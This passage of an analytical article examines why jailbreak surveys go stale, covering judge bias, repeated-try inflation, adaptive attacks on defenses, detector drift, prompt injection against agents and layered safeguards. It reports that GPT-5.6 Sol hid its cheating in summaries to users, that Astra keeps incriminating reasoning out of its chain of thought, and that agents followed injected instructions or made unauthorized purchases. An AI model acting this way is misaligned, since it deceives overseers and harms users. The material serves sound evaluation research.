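Here T is the number of days from the search cut-off date to the day of reading, and m is the average number of days that a model leads. Dividing the 852 days from February 29, 2024 to June 30, 2026 by 17 gives an average of about 50 days, close to the median. For a survey read one year after its cut-off date, N is 365 / 50, or about 7.

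A hypothetical survey, set against real model releases, shows when these changes happen. Suppose its authors stop searching for papers on June 30, 2025, screen them for two months and write for three. They submit the survey on November 30, the journal publishes it 180 days later, and someone reads it on June 30, 2026. The table shows which models took the lead at each stage, based on the release dates and scores that Epoch AI published. Its estimate of new jailbreak papers uses the average rate of the 258 papers from 2022 to 2024, which is probably too low for 2025 and 2026.

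| Stage | Dates | New leaders on the ECI | New jailbreak papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | July 1 to August 31, 2025 | GPT-5 | 23 |
| Writing | September 1 to November 30, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 33 |
| Review and publication | December 1, 2025 to May 29, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 66 |
| Publication to reading | May 30 to June 30, 2026 | None | 12 |

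The lead changes seven times, and 134 new jailbreak papers appear, about half as many as Hong and colleagues reviewed in total. Four of the seven changes and about half of the papers come during review and publication, when the authors have the least control over timing. If they repeated their search just before submission, they could include the first 56 papers but not the 66 that follow.

The models also improve considerably during the year. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has an ECI score of 147.1, and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3. *Frontier Lag* uses 12 points as the typical difference between major model generations, so these two models are more than a generation apart.

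The ECI measures what models can do, not how well they resist jailbreaks, so a new leader may be harder or easier to jailbreak than the model before it. The number of lead changes is also a poor measure of how many models a jailbreak survey would need to cover. At least nine Claude models came out during the example's twelve months, but the table lists none of them because none had the highest score at the end of its release day. A survey author who wanted to keep the Claude results current would still have had to add them.

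Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 154.7 points to 153.4, a difference well within the uncertainty of both scores. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also notes that the lead now changes more often but by smaller margins.

Past rankings can change too, because Epoch recalculates the scores as it adds models and benchmarks. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch had ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the table accompanying Epoch's count of 17 leaders, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Under the ranking ProPakistani reported, the reader in the example would be eight leaders behind instead of seven.

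### How old the tested models already are

The example starts at the search cut-off date, but the papers found by then already describe older models. Two audits measure this delay in different ways, though neither draws its sample from jailbreak papers.

*Frontier Lag* measures it in index points. For each paper, the researchers took the highest-scoring model that the paper tested and compared it with the best model available to the public at the time of the test:

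gap = ECI of the best available model − ECI of the best model in the paper

The researchers could calculate the gap for 12,668 of the 18,574 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. They compare this with the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For the middle half of the papers, the gap ranged from 1.12 to 16.72 points. It also grew by about 4 points a year because the tested models improved more slowly than the best ones.

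The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers think the tests took place. Most papers do not give a test date, so the researchers assumed that each test happened 180 days before publication. If they instead assume a full year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, because fewer strong models existed at that time. The median is similarly low, at 3.52 points, for the 746 papers in this analysis that give a test date. These papers may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, medical papers give a date much more often than coding papers.

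The audit therefore can't separate the effect of researchers choosing weaker models from the effect of models aging while papers waited for publication. For someone reading a new paper, the total gap matters more than its cause. Assuming no delay, the median gap is 14.84 points, which is roughly the gap on the day of publication.

Some models remain common in papers long after better ones come out. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the most common main model in papers from the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the main model was GPT-3.5 or older. But most of these papers list the model only as "ChatGPT", which the researchers counted as GPT-3.5 from June 2023. Some of the teams probably used a newer model.

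Iacono found that in 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old when the study came out. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints; the remaining study was a laboratory's own report. Even in an article published three days after the journal accepted it, the newest model was about 287 days old.

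New preprints can also rely on old models. In three preprints posted on July 15, 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old. The ages in the audit may be too low, because Iacono used the newest model in each study even if most of the experiments involved older ones.

Iacono chose the studies in this second sample to cover a wide range of tasks and types of publication, without a fixed search procedure. One person did all the coding. The medians describe only these 40 studies and can't be used as estimates for the whole field.

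If jailbreak papers had the same median ages, the invented survey would be further behind than its cut-off date suggests. The newest model in a preprint posted on June 30, 2025 would date from early May 2025, and the newest in a journal article published that day would date from the end of May 2024. When the reader opens the survey a year later, these models would be about 14 and 25 months old. Papers from earlier in the search would usually describe even older models.

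The true ages of the models tested in jailbreak papers could be higher or lower. Researchers who post attacks quickly as preprints may test newer models than those tested in medical articles. Others keep using old open-weight models because white-box attacks need access to the weights, or because they want to compare a new attack with earlier results on the same model.

Testing an old model does not make a result false. *Frontier Lag* states explicitly that how far a model is behind the best ones does not measure how far a result is from the truth, and it did not rerun any tests to see whether conclusions had changed. A company that still uses an older open-weight model may even find an old paper more useful than a new one.

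### The arXiv rule on review articles

Until late 2025, survey authors could avoid part of the publication delay by posting a preprint on arXiv. Since October 2025, according to the announcement *Attention Authors*, arXiv has considered computer science surveys only after they have passed peer review and a journal or conference has accepted them. The same rule applies to position papers, which argue for a view. The Decoder reports that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject the paper without it. Because authors can still post these papers after peer review, a 404 Media headline overstated the change by saying that arXiv would no longer accept them at all.

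arXiv introduced the rule because of the large number of poor review articles, many of them written with AI. It complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", as 404 Media reports. The Decoder describes the growing number of submissions as a strain on arXiv's volunteer moderators. Fewer weak surveys would also help readers, particularly newcomers who cannot yet tell a careful survey from a careless one. Reviewers can catch plain errors, such as the attribution of Meta's Llama models to Google in the survey by Chen and colleagues. They can also ask why the authors left out a well-known attack, or whether two success rates in the same table are really comparable.

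Because of the rule, most people have to wait several more months to read the survey. Under the old practice, the authors in the example could have posted their survey on November 30, 2025. By then, the lead on the ECI had changed three times since their search, and about 56 new jailbreak papers had appeared. If they have to wait until the journal publishes the survey at the end of May 2026, the numbers rise to seven changes and about 122 papers. They might be able to post it somewhat earlier, since the rule requires only acceptance. But acceptance can come shortly before publication. The journal that published the article Iacono found had accepted it three days earlier.

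The rule also delays surveys more than the papers they cover, because it applies only to review articles and position papers. A team with a new attack can still post its results before peer review, but a survey author who collects those results has to wait for it. A paper that combines a review with new experiments, as Hong and colleagues' does, might count as research, depending on how arXiv's moderators classify it.

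Authors can publish a preprint outside arXiv. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, offers to host review articles by Stanford authors and immediately gives each a permanent identifier (DOI). This shortens the delay for people who know where to look, but many readers may never see a survey in a university's archive. A commentator quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* says arXiv is arguably taking over the role of journals and conferences in computer science and AI. If so, a survey that isn't on arXiv will reach fewer of the researchers who could use or correct it.

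arXiv has since taken a more targeted measure against careless use of AI. In July 2026, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked text from a language model. Examples of the evidence arXiv looks for include references to papers that do not exist and instructions that the model left in the text. Authors who check their work lose no time under this policy. However, it would not stop a survey that lists real papers accurately and has nothing useful to say about them, so it cannot fully replace peer review.

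Whether the added review is worth the delay depends on what readers want from a jailbreak survey. Six more months make little difference to an explanation of what a white-box attack is, and a reviewer may well improve it. For a table of success rates on current models, the delay probably does more harm than the review does good, because a reviewer can check that the rates were copied correctly but usually cannot rerun the attacks on newer models.

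The rule could also affect how authors keep existing surveys current. arXiv lets authors replace a posted paper with a revised version, which would let them add new attacks without starting again. The rule in *Attention Authors* concerns review articles that authors want to submit, and it is unclear from this wording whether a new version of a survey from before October 2025 also needs peer review. If it does not, authors can update older surveys at any time but must wait for a journal or conference to accept a new survey before they can post even the first version. If it does, a journal or conference would have to accept each update, and few authors would be likely to revise a survey every few months.

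## Attack and defense results overturned by later tests

The figures in a survey can also become misleading even when the models stay the same, because researchers find better ways to measure attacks and defenses. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. Their paper included part of an answer that looked like the start of bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and read the answers in full. Most were empty or incoherent, and the full answers about explosives contained nothing an attacker could use. A survey that repeats the 43% figure will probably lead readers to think the attack is more dangerous than it is.

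### Refusal phrases and useful answers

Many researchers had counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a successful jailbreak. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models, most of them answers to jailbreak prompts, and compared the median ratings with the scores of several automatic judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average. Four judges that used a language model scored them between 0.15 and 0.35 too high, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 too low. The phrase check also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

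The researchers' own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague answer therefore scores almost as low as a refusal. On average, this judge's scores were only 0.01 above the human ratings.

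The researchers suspected that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to prompts for Dolphin, a model that rarely refuses, and to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. A phrase check misses this loss of quality, so it overrates these jailbreaks the most.

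The problem remained two years later. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests. They scored the answers with a keyword check for refusals, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a larger Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives success rates, averaged over the three models, for four of the attacks and for the unchanged requests.

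| Attack | Keyword check | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting the request | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under the keyword check and last under Qwen3's scoring. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers from Vicuna that the classifier's scoring model had selected, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such answers contain no refusal, but they also give no help. Whether a survey presented translation as a serious threat would therefore depend on which scoring method its sources used.

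No judge in the table is consistently the strictest. The classifier rejected every answer to the fictional scenarios but accepted most of the translations. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their Qwen3 judge against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true rate, but the reading of the Vicuna answers suggests that it is much closer to the true rate than 96% is.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, compared judges on harder cases. They ran 11 jailbreak methods with 60 harmful questions on GPT-4o mini, discarded answers with refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and labeled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. An answer was a success only if the model had understood the question and answered it completely and clearly. The published rates imply that just 73 of the 330 answers met this standard. A judge that labeled everything a failure would therefore have been right 77.9%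 of the time. These are the results for some of the eight earlier methods and for JailMeter itself:

| Judging method | Correct labels | Share of real successes found | Share of claimed successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% | 23.6% |
| *Do Anything Now* | 70.6% | 0% | 0% |
| HarmBench (prompt version) | 79.7% | 80.8% | 52.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 25.7% | 69.2% |
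| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |

The JailbreakRadar judge, from the study by Chu and colleagues, labeled about 305 of the 330 answers (92%) as successes, while human labelers marked only 22% as successes. In the original study, the same judging method had agreed with people on almost 95% of responses. Both results can be correct, because Huang and colleagues removed the easy refusals, ran the method on a different model and required a complete answer.

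JailMeter does better partly because it discards much of the answer before judging it. One component splits the answer into pieces, and another selects those that relate to the original question. Two more score the selection for relevance and brevity, and JailMeter repeats the selection until the combined score stops improving. The last component then decides whether the remaining text answers the question.

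Huang and colleagues reassessed the 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, using a smaller, cheaper version of this judge that was right on 95.2% of the 330 answers. Some methods did much worse than in the papers that had introduced them. These methods typically rewrite the harmful question or break it into parts, and the model may then answer a different question from the one the attacker began with. Success rates were generally lower on newer models. As in the tests by Hong and colleagues, some small models had low rates only because they could not follow the complicated prompts.

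This reassessment has its own weaknesses. All 330 answers came from GPT-4o mini, and the smaller judge was trained on answers by that model and Llama 2, so its accuracy on the other models is uncertain. Huang and colleagues also used their own 60 questions, which may explain part of the drop from the original rates.

It would be convenient if a survey author could correct old success rates by a fixed amount for each judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why this fails. If a is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports is on average

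reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose that an attack really succeeds half the time on two models and that the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. If TPR is 76% and FPR 16% for the first model, the reported rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the second model, it is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

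Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, scored more than five million answers with two common judges, HarmBench's classifier and a small StrongREJECT model. The gap between the success rates from the two judges varied by attack and by model, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Because the gap varies, a correction for the choice of judge that is right for one row of a survey's table can be wrong for another.

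### More tries and higher success rates

A 2023 paper reported that its attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, an older optimization attack. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack's result for each request was selected from 392 answers, while GCG's came from only one. They compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for a new drug and after three years for the old one. Both percentages could be accurate, but they do not show which attack is better.

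If tries are independent, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, since 1 − (1 − 0.01)^392 ≈ 0.98.

Real tries are not independent, however, and the result also depends on how the chances are spread over the requests. Imagine three sets of 100 requests, each with an average success rate of 1% on the first try:

| How the chances are spread | Success rate with 1 try | Success rate with 100 tries |
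|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% |
| Ten requests have a 10% chance, the others none | 1% | 10% |
| One request always works, the others never | 1% | 1% |

Sampling settings can change this spread. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 requests to Llama 2 models 49 times under each of 49 settings. At most settings, about 20% of single tries succeeded. Raising the temperature, which made the answers more varied, hardly changed that rate but increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

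An attacker may not need a jailbreak. On a single try, Llama 2-7B answered none of the 50 unchanged requests used by Nguyen and colleagues, whichever judge they used. They then sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature. The keyword check found at least one success for every request, and the Qwen3 judge found one for half of them. The researchers' informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain requests from the study by Chu and colleagues 50 times at a high temperature and got a success rate of 83% on Llama 2-7B. The best jailbreak in that study had reached 88% on the same model. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little, and it is unclear how much the jailbreak added to asking repeatedly.

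Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, and its errors are independent, it will report a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 tries even if no answer was harmful. The same judge would seem almost perfect when checked on single answers. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who allow many tries account for the judge's false positives and read the apparent successes themselves.

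Changing the number of tries each attack gets can reverse their ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave the fictional-scenario attack one answer per request and the rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Rewriting won by 64% to 32%. They then gave the fictional scenario five answers and rewriting one search of up to five rounds, and the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%. Cutting the number of searches also reduced the variety of starting points, so the number of answers alone may not explain the reversal. The researchers ran each version once and do not claim statistical significance. Still, a survey that copied either ranking without the number of tries would mislead readers.

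### Requests that are not harmful

A success rate also depends on whether the test requests deserve a refusal. The 160 questions in the study by Chu and colleagues were supposed to violate providers' policies. Without any jailbreak, models answered between 31% and 52% of them, and in some categories more than 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the requests included questions such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks worked particularly well in this category, but part of that success may be models answering acceptable questions.

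The same doubt applies to the 68.9% figure for GPT-4 in the survey by Shayegani and colleagues. Souly and colleagues point out that one of the machine-written questions behind that figure is whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms". The question lists no symptoms, so no model can answer it properly. They also found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, are for bomb-making instructions, so a model's response to this one subject counts 24 times.

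Many test sets are also small. Beyer and colleagues found that common collections have 100 to 500 requests and that researchers often use only 40 to 159 of them, sometimes without saying how they chose them. Two results from about 150 requests can differ by ten points by chance alone, as with the tests that Chu and colleagues repeated every two weeks. Results also vary with the test setup. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the prompt format, numerical precision and filtering, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

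### Defenses tested on old attacks

Most of these problems make attacks look stronger than they are, but papers on defenses often make attacks look weaker. Someone who develops a defense usually tests it on published attacks, and may adjust it until they fail. But the people who designed those attacks did not know about the defense, so they did not try to get around it. An adaptive attack, which is designed with the defense in mind, is a much harder test.

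Sometimes testing a different kind of attack is enough to overturn a defense result. Developers trained the model R2D2 to resist GCG, an attack that tries to make the model begin its answer with a particular agreeable phrase. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2 also holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for such a phrase. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. A paper that tested only attacks that aim for a set phrase would have made R2D2 look robust in general.

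In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defenses. Those rates may still be accurate for the attacks tested at the time, but a survey author who concluded from them that a defense stops jailbreaks was wrong even before the 2025 results, because nobody had yet tried a strong attack on it.

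A claim about a defense can also be right at first and become outdated as attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied this in *JailbreaksOverTime* using detectors, which are classifiers that flag jailbreak prompts before they reach a model. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on them, and the researchers used the votes to estimate which prompts people would have used each day. They took others from Shen and colleagues' collection and relabeled them by hand.

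A detector trained only on the first month of data missed a growing share of jailbreaks over the next nine months, rising from 0.2% to 5.5%. An attacker can try several prompts. If each prompt had an independent chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of 20 did so would rise from about 4% to 68%. The true increase is probably smaller, because a detector that catches one prompt will often catch similar ones, and a prompt that gets past the detector may still fail on the model.

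Regular retraining solved most of the problem in these data. Each week, Piet and colleagues had the detector label the new prompts, then retrained it on those labels. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on human labels gave the same result. The method worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognize most new ones. It worked less well when the detector started with only one week of labeled data.

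The retrained detector was much weaker against attacks that did not resemble its training data. For two automated methods, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. A second system, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so their results show how a detector becomes less accurate as ordinary users share new prompts. An attacker who does adapt could make it fail much sooner. A survey that gives the detector's accuracy also needs to include when it was last trained.

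### Common benchmarks and fixed judges

Souly and colleagues blamed exaggerated success rates on the lack of a good common benchmark. Many misleading comparisons would disappear if every team used the same requests, number of tries and judge. Shared test harnesses, which are programs that run many attacks under the same conditions, make this easier. A common judge that rates usefulness would also have given the Scots Gaelic attack a low score from the start.

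Two papers that name the same judge may have used different versions of it. StrongREJECT, for example, is available as a set of instructions for any large model and as a small model that researchers can download. Nguyen and colleagues gave the instructions to Qwen3 and noted that the original accuracy checks do not apply to this version. A provider can also change a hosted judge, as Souly and colleagues, who created StrongREJECT, warned, but it cannot change a copy that researchers have downloaded.

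Even a judge that never changes can become less accurate, because new attacks and models produce new kinds of answers. In 2024, StrongREJECT's scores closely matched human judgments. On the answers that Huang and colleagues collected for their 2026 paper, a judge using the same instructions found only about a quarter of the real successes. Huang and colleagues also defined success differently and left out obvious refusals, which may explain some of the drop. But a team that kept using StrongREJECT to keep its results comparable could now be missing many successful attacks, whereas older judges had reported too many.

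A fixed set of test requests also goes out of date. Souly and colleagues chose requests that all the major providers prohibited, but noted that these policies can change quickly. OpenAI, for instance, had recently lifted its ban on military uses. They also found that two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and suspected that developers had trained the newer models against GCG. If developers also train models against the requests in a public benchmark, a lower success rate may mean only that the model has learned to refuse those requests.

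As a compromise, Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers report results from several popular judges, use complete test sets, and compare attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. For each new attack or defense, researchers would also check about 100 answers by hand to see whether the judge still works. Scoring the same answers with an old and a new judge takes little compute compared with running the attacks again, and it shows how much of a difference in results comes from the judge.

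Beyer and colleagues also present the case against stricter standards. Small test sets let university teams with little computing power test ideas, and 50 requests are enough to show that an attack works if its effect is large. Research on image generation advanced quickly even though the usual quality measures often disagreed with people's judgments. These are good reasons not to dismiss papers with imperfect measurements, but they help a survey author less. A researcher may only need to know that an attack sometimes works, whereas a table that ranks ten attacks by success rate is useful only if the differences between them are real.

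## Reasoning models, agents and layered safeguards

Even with better measurement, a survey becomes inaccurate if its tables have no column for what researchers now test. A typical entry from 2023 lists an attack, a model and a success rate. The survey author could usually assume that the model answered immediately, the attacker was the person typing, any harm was in the text of the answer, and the attacker's main obstacle was the model itself. These assumptions don't hold for reasoning models, agents and layered safeguards, so only adding rows for new models leaves out much of what determines the results.

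### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. How much it writes depends partly on a setting for reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's account of its tests before release, covers three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It shows performance as a curve over levels of effort instead of a single score. If each model were tested at four levels of effort, with safeguards on and off, the name GPT-5.6 would cover 24 test conditions.

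The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that letting agents use more computation changes their measured capability and how fast the best models seem to improve. The effect of extra reasoning effort on jailbreaks is less clear. A model that reasons for longer may notice that a disguised request is harmful, but it may also work out a complicated prompt that it would otherwise have misunderstood, as some small models did in the tests by Hong and colleagues. If a paper doesn't report the effort setting, a survey author therefore can't tell whether that setting raised or lowered the jailbreak success rate.

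Hidden reasoning also complicates the old division between white-box and black-box attackers. When the institute tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI let it read the monitoring model's chain of thought, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' decisions in real time. OpenAI calls this grey-box access and notes that real attackers would not have it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's own testers could often read the chain of thought of Astra, Sol's successor, which made jailbreaks easier to find. If a survey lists such tests as black-box, readers will overestimate what an ordinary user could do.

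A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it reads a model's reasoning or only its final message. The UK institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning tasks with impossibly high targets. Sol often played down or left out its cheating in its summaries for users, while its reasoning described the same steps as cheating. A judge that read only the final message would have missed this behavior, although this was not a jailbreak test. In another test, monitors that read Sol's reasoning were much more reliable than monitors that saw only its actions. The advantage of reading the reasoning could shrink. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write incriminating information in it.

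### Agents

In an ordinary jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants a forbidden answer. An agent also reads web pages, emails and files written by other people. OpenAI therefore distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the company running the system, from indirect prompt injection, in which instructions in someone else's text redirect the agent. The user is often the victim of an indirect attack, since the agent may send their files to a stranger while appearing to do what they asked. The attacker may not even have an account with the provider, so a survey's column for "access to the model" doesn't describe the attack well.

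Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 indirect attacks against OpenAI's models in coding, computer use and tool use. The attacks were meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Gray Swan took the attacks from competitions in the first months of 2026, before OpenAI released either model, so the attackers had probably not adapted them to these two, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

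Results on OpenAI's older tests were very different. In a test of injected instructions from connected services, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000. OpenAI has since dropped this test because recent models score too close to the maximum. A survey that reported only Sol's perfect score would suggest that prompt injection was solved for that model, even though Gray Swan could still attack it successfully in over a quarter of scenarios.

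Long tasks make the usual success rate misleading in another way. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working. Suppose that a jailbreak gets past the safeguards at each step with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one block ends the task. The chance of finishing n steps is then

Pr(task completed) = pⁿ

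With p = 95% and n = 50, the result is about 8%. A survey table could therefore show an alarming 95% success rate on single requests even though the attacker rarely completes the task. The estimate is too low if the agent can retry a blocked step, although retries help less if the provider suspends the account after a few blocks.

An agent can also do harm when nobody has attacked it. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data, in 18.8% of cases without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and in 8.0% with one. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. These failures of judgment don't belong in a jailbreak table, although the harmful action could be the same as in an indirect attack.

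Another of OpenAI's tests is harder to classify. An agent with a browsing task could find a message board where other agents had supposedly posted instructions to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. The user had not asked for any contact with the board. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, and Astra in none. A survey describing such a result needs to state who wrote the harmful instructions, what the user wanted and what the agent did. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behavior, so Sol's 52% rate is weak evidence of how often it happens in normal use.

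### Layered safeguards

Shayegani and colleagues could discuss external filters one at a time. An attacker on a recent model faces several protections at once. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse harmful requests. As Sol and Terra generate an answer, classifiers examine patterns in their internal activations, the numbers a model computes along the way. If a pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to block it. A fast classifier also looks for messages about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer too. OpenAI can review, restrict or ban accounts that trigger too many warnings.

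One attack on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much these layers can matter. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and measured how many tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark an attacker could solve with it:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards during early testing | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards after further changes | 0% |

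The top two rows differ by only 0.6 points, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model, whereas many of the jailbreaks Souly and colleagues tested had made answers worse. In the other rows, the same jailbreak on the same model succeeded 10% or 0% of the time, depending on the safeguards. The final 0% applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had already studied when it made the changes.

Many published results still cover only one layer. OpenAI cites Astra's refusal of 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, as evidence that the model itself improved. The Astra system card also describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models had designed to work on earlier GPT models. The earlier models do badly on these prompts for that reason, so the comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement. Zahran and colleagues' retests of jailbreaks that had already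 worked have a similar bias. OpenAI partly addressed the problem by generating half of the prompts with an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training.

Even a model name and a date may not identify the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI, by contrast, offers Astra with different safeguards under one name. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating that a security flaw can be exploited. Under Daybreak Blue, an arrangement for authorized defensive security work, it completed 92%. The higher rate doesn't indicate weak safeguards, because OpenAI wants these users to get help.

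Testing can change a researcher's access to a model. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers high-risk, and a researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests may have their account classified this way. Later attacks in the test could then fail because of the earlier ones. Safeguards also vary by interface. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions outside the user's instructions, but it doesn't apply this monitoring to one of its programming interfaces, and on another it can't automatically pause some conversations.

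Before they can count successes, researchers also have to know what the safeguards are supposed to block. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It blocks the first two. Dual-use requests are those that could help both attackers and defenders. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a list of harms that the classifiers are and aren't meant to stop, and a draft framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Survey readers would learn more from a severity rating than from a yes or no, though they may not want to rely on a provider's own definition of a failure.

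An outside group can also disagree with the developer about which requests a model should refuse. Astra scored 0.998 for safety on OpenAI's own set of severe biology requests, without the other layers. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, and the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both figures can be right because the test sets differ.

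### Differences between domains

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team's work at the UK institute, Davies (2025) says the team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one unnamed model for requests related to biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Davies thinks this difference is why people disagree so much about jailbreaks. A company can truthfully report strong protection in one narrow area while users post toxic outputs from the same model on the day of its release.

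The choice of test requests could then almost entirely determine the result. Suppose experts have one hour per domain to attack Davies's model, and any jailbreak they find works on every request in its domain. They would fail on biology and succeed elsewhere. The attack success rate would be 90% on a test set with 10 biology requests out of 100, and 10% on a set with 90. HarmBench and similar collections mix many kinds of harm, so one average for a recent model may describe neither its best-defended domain nor the others.

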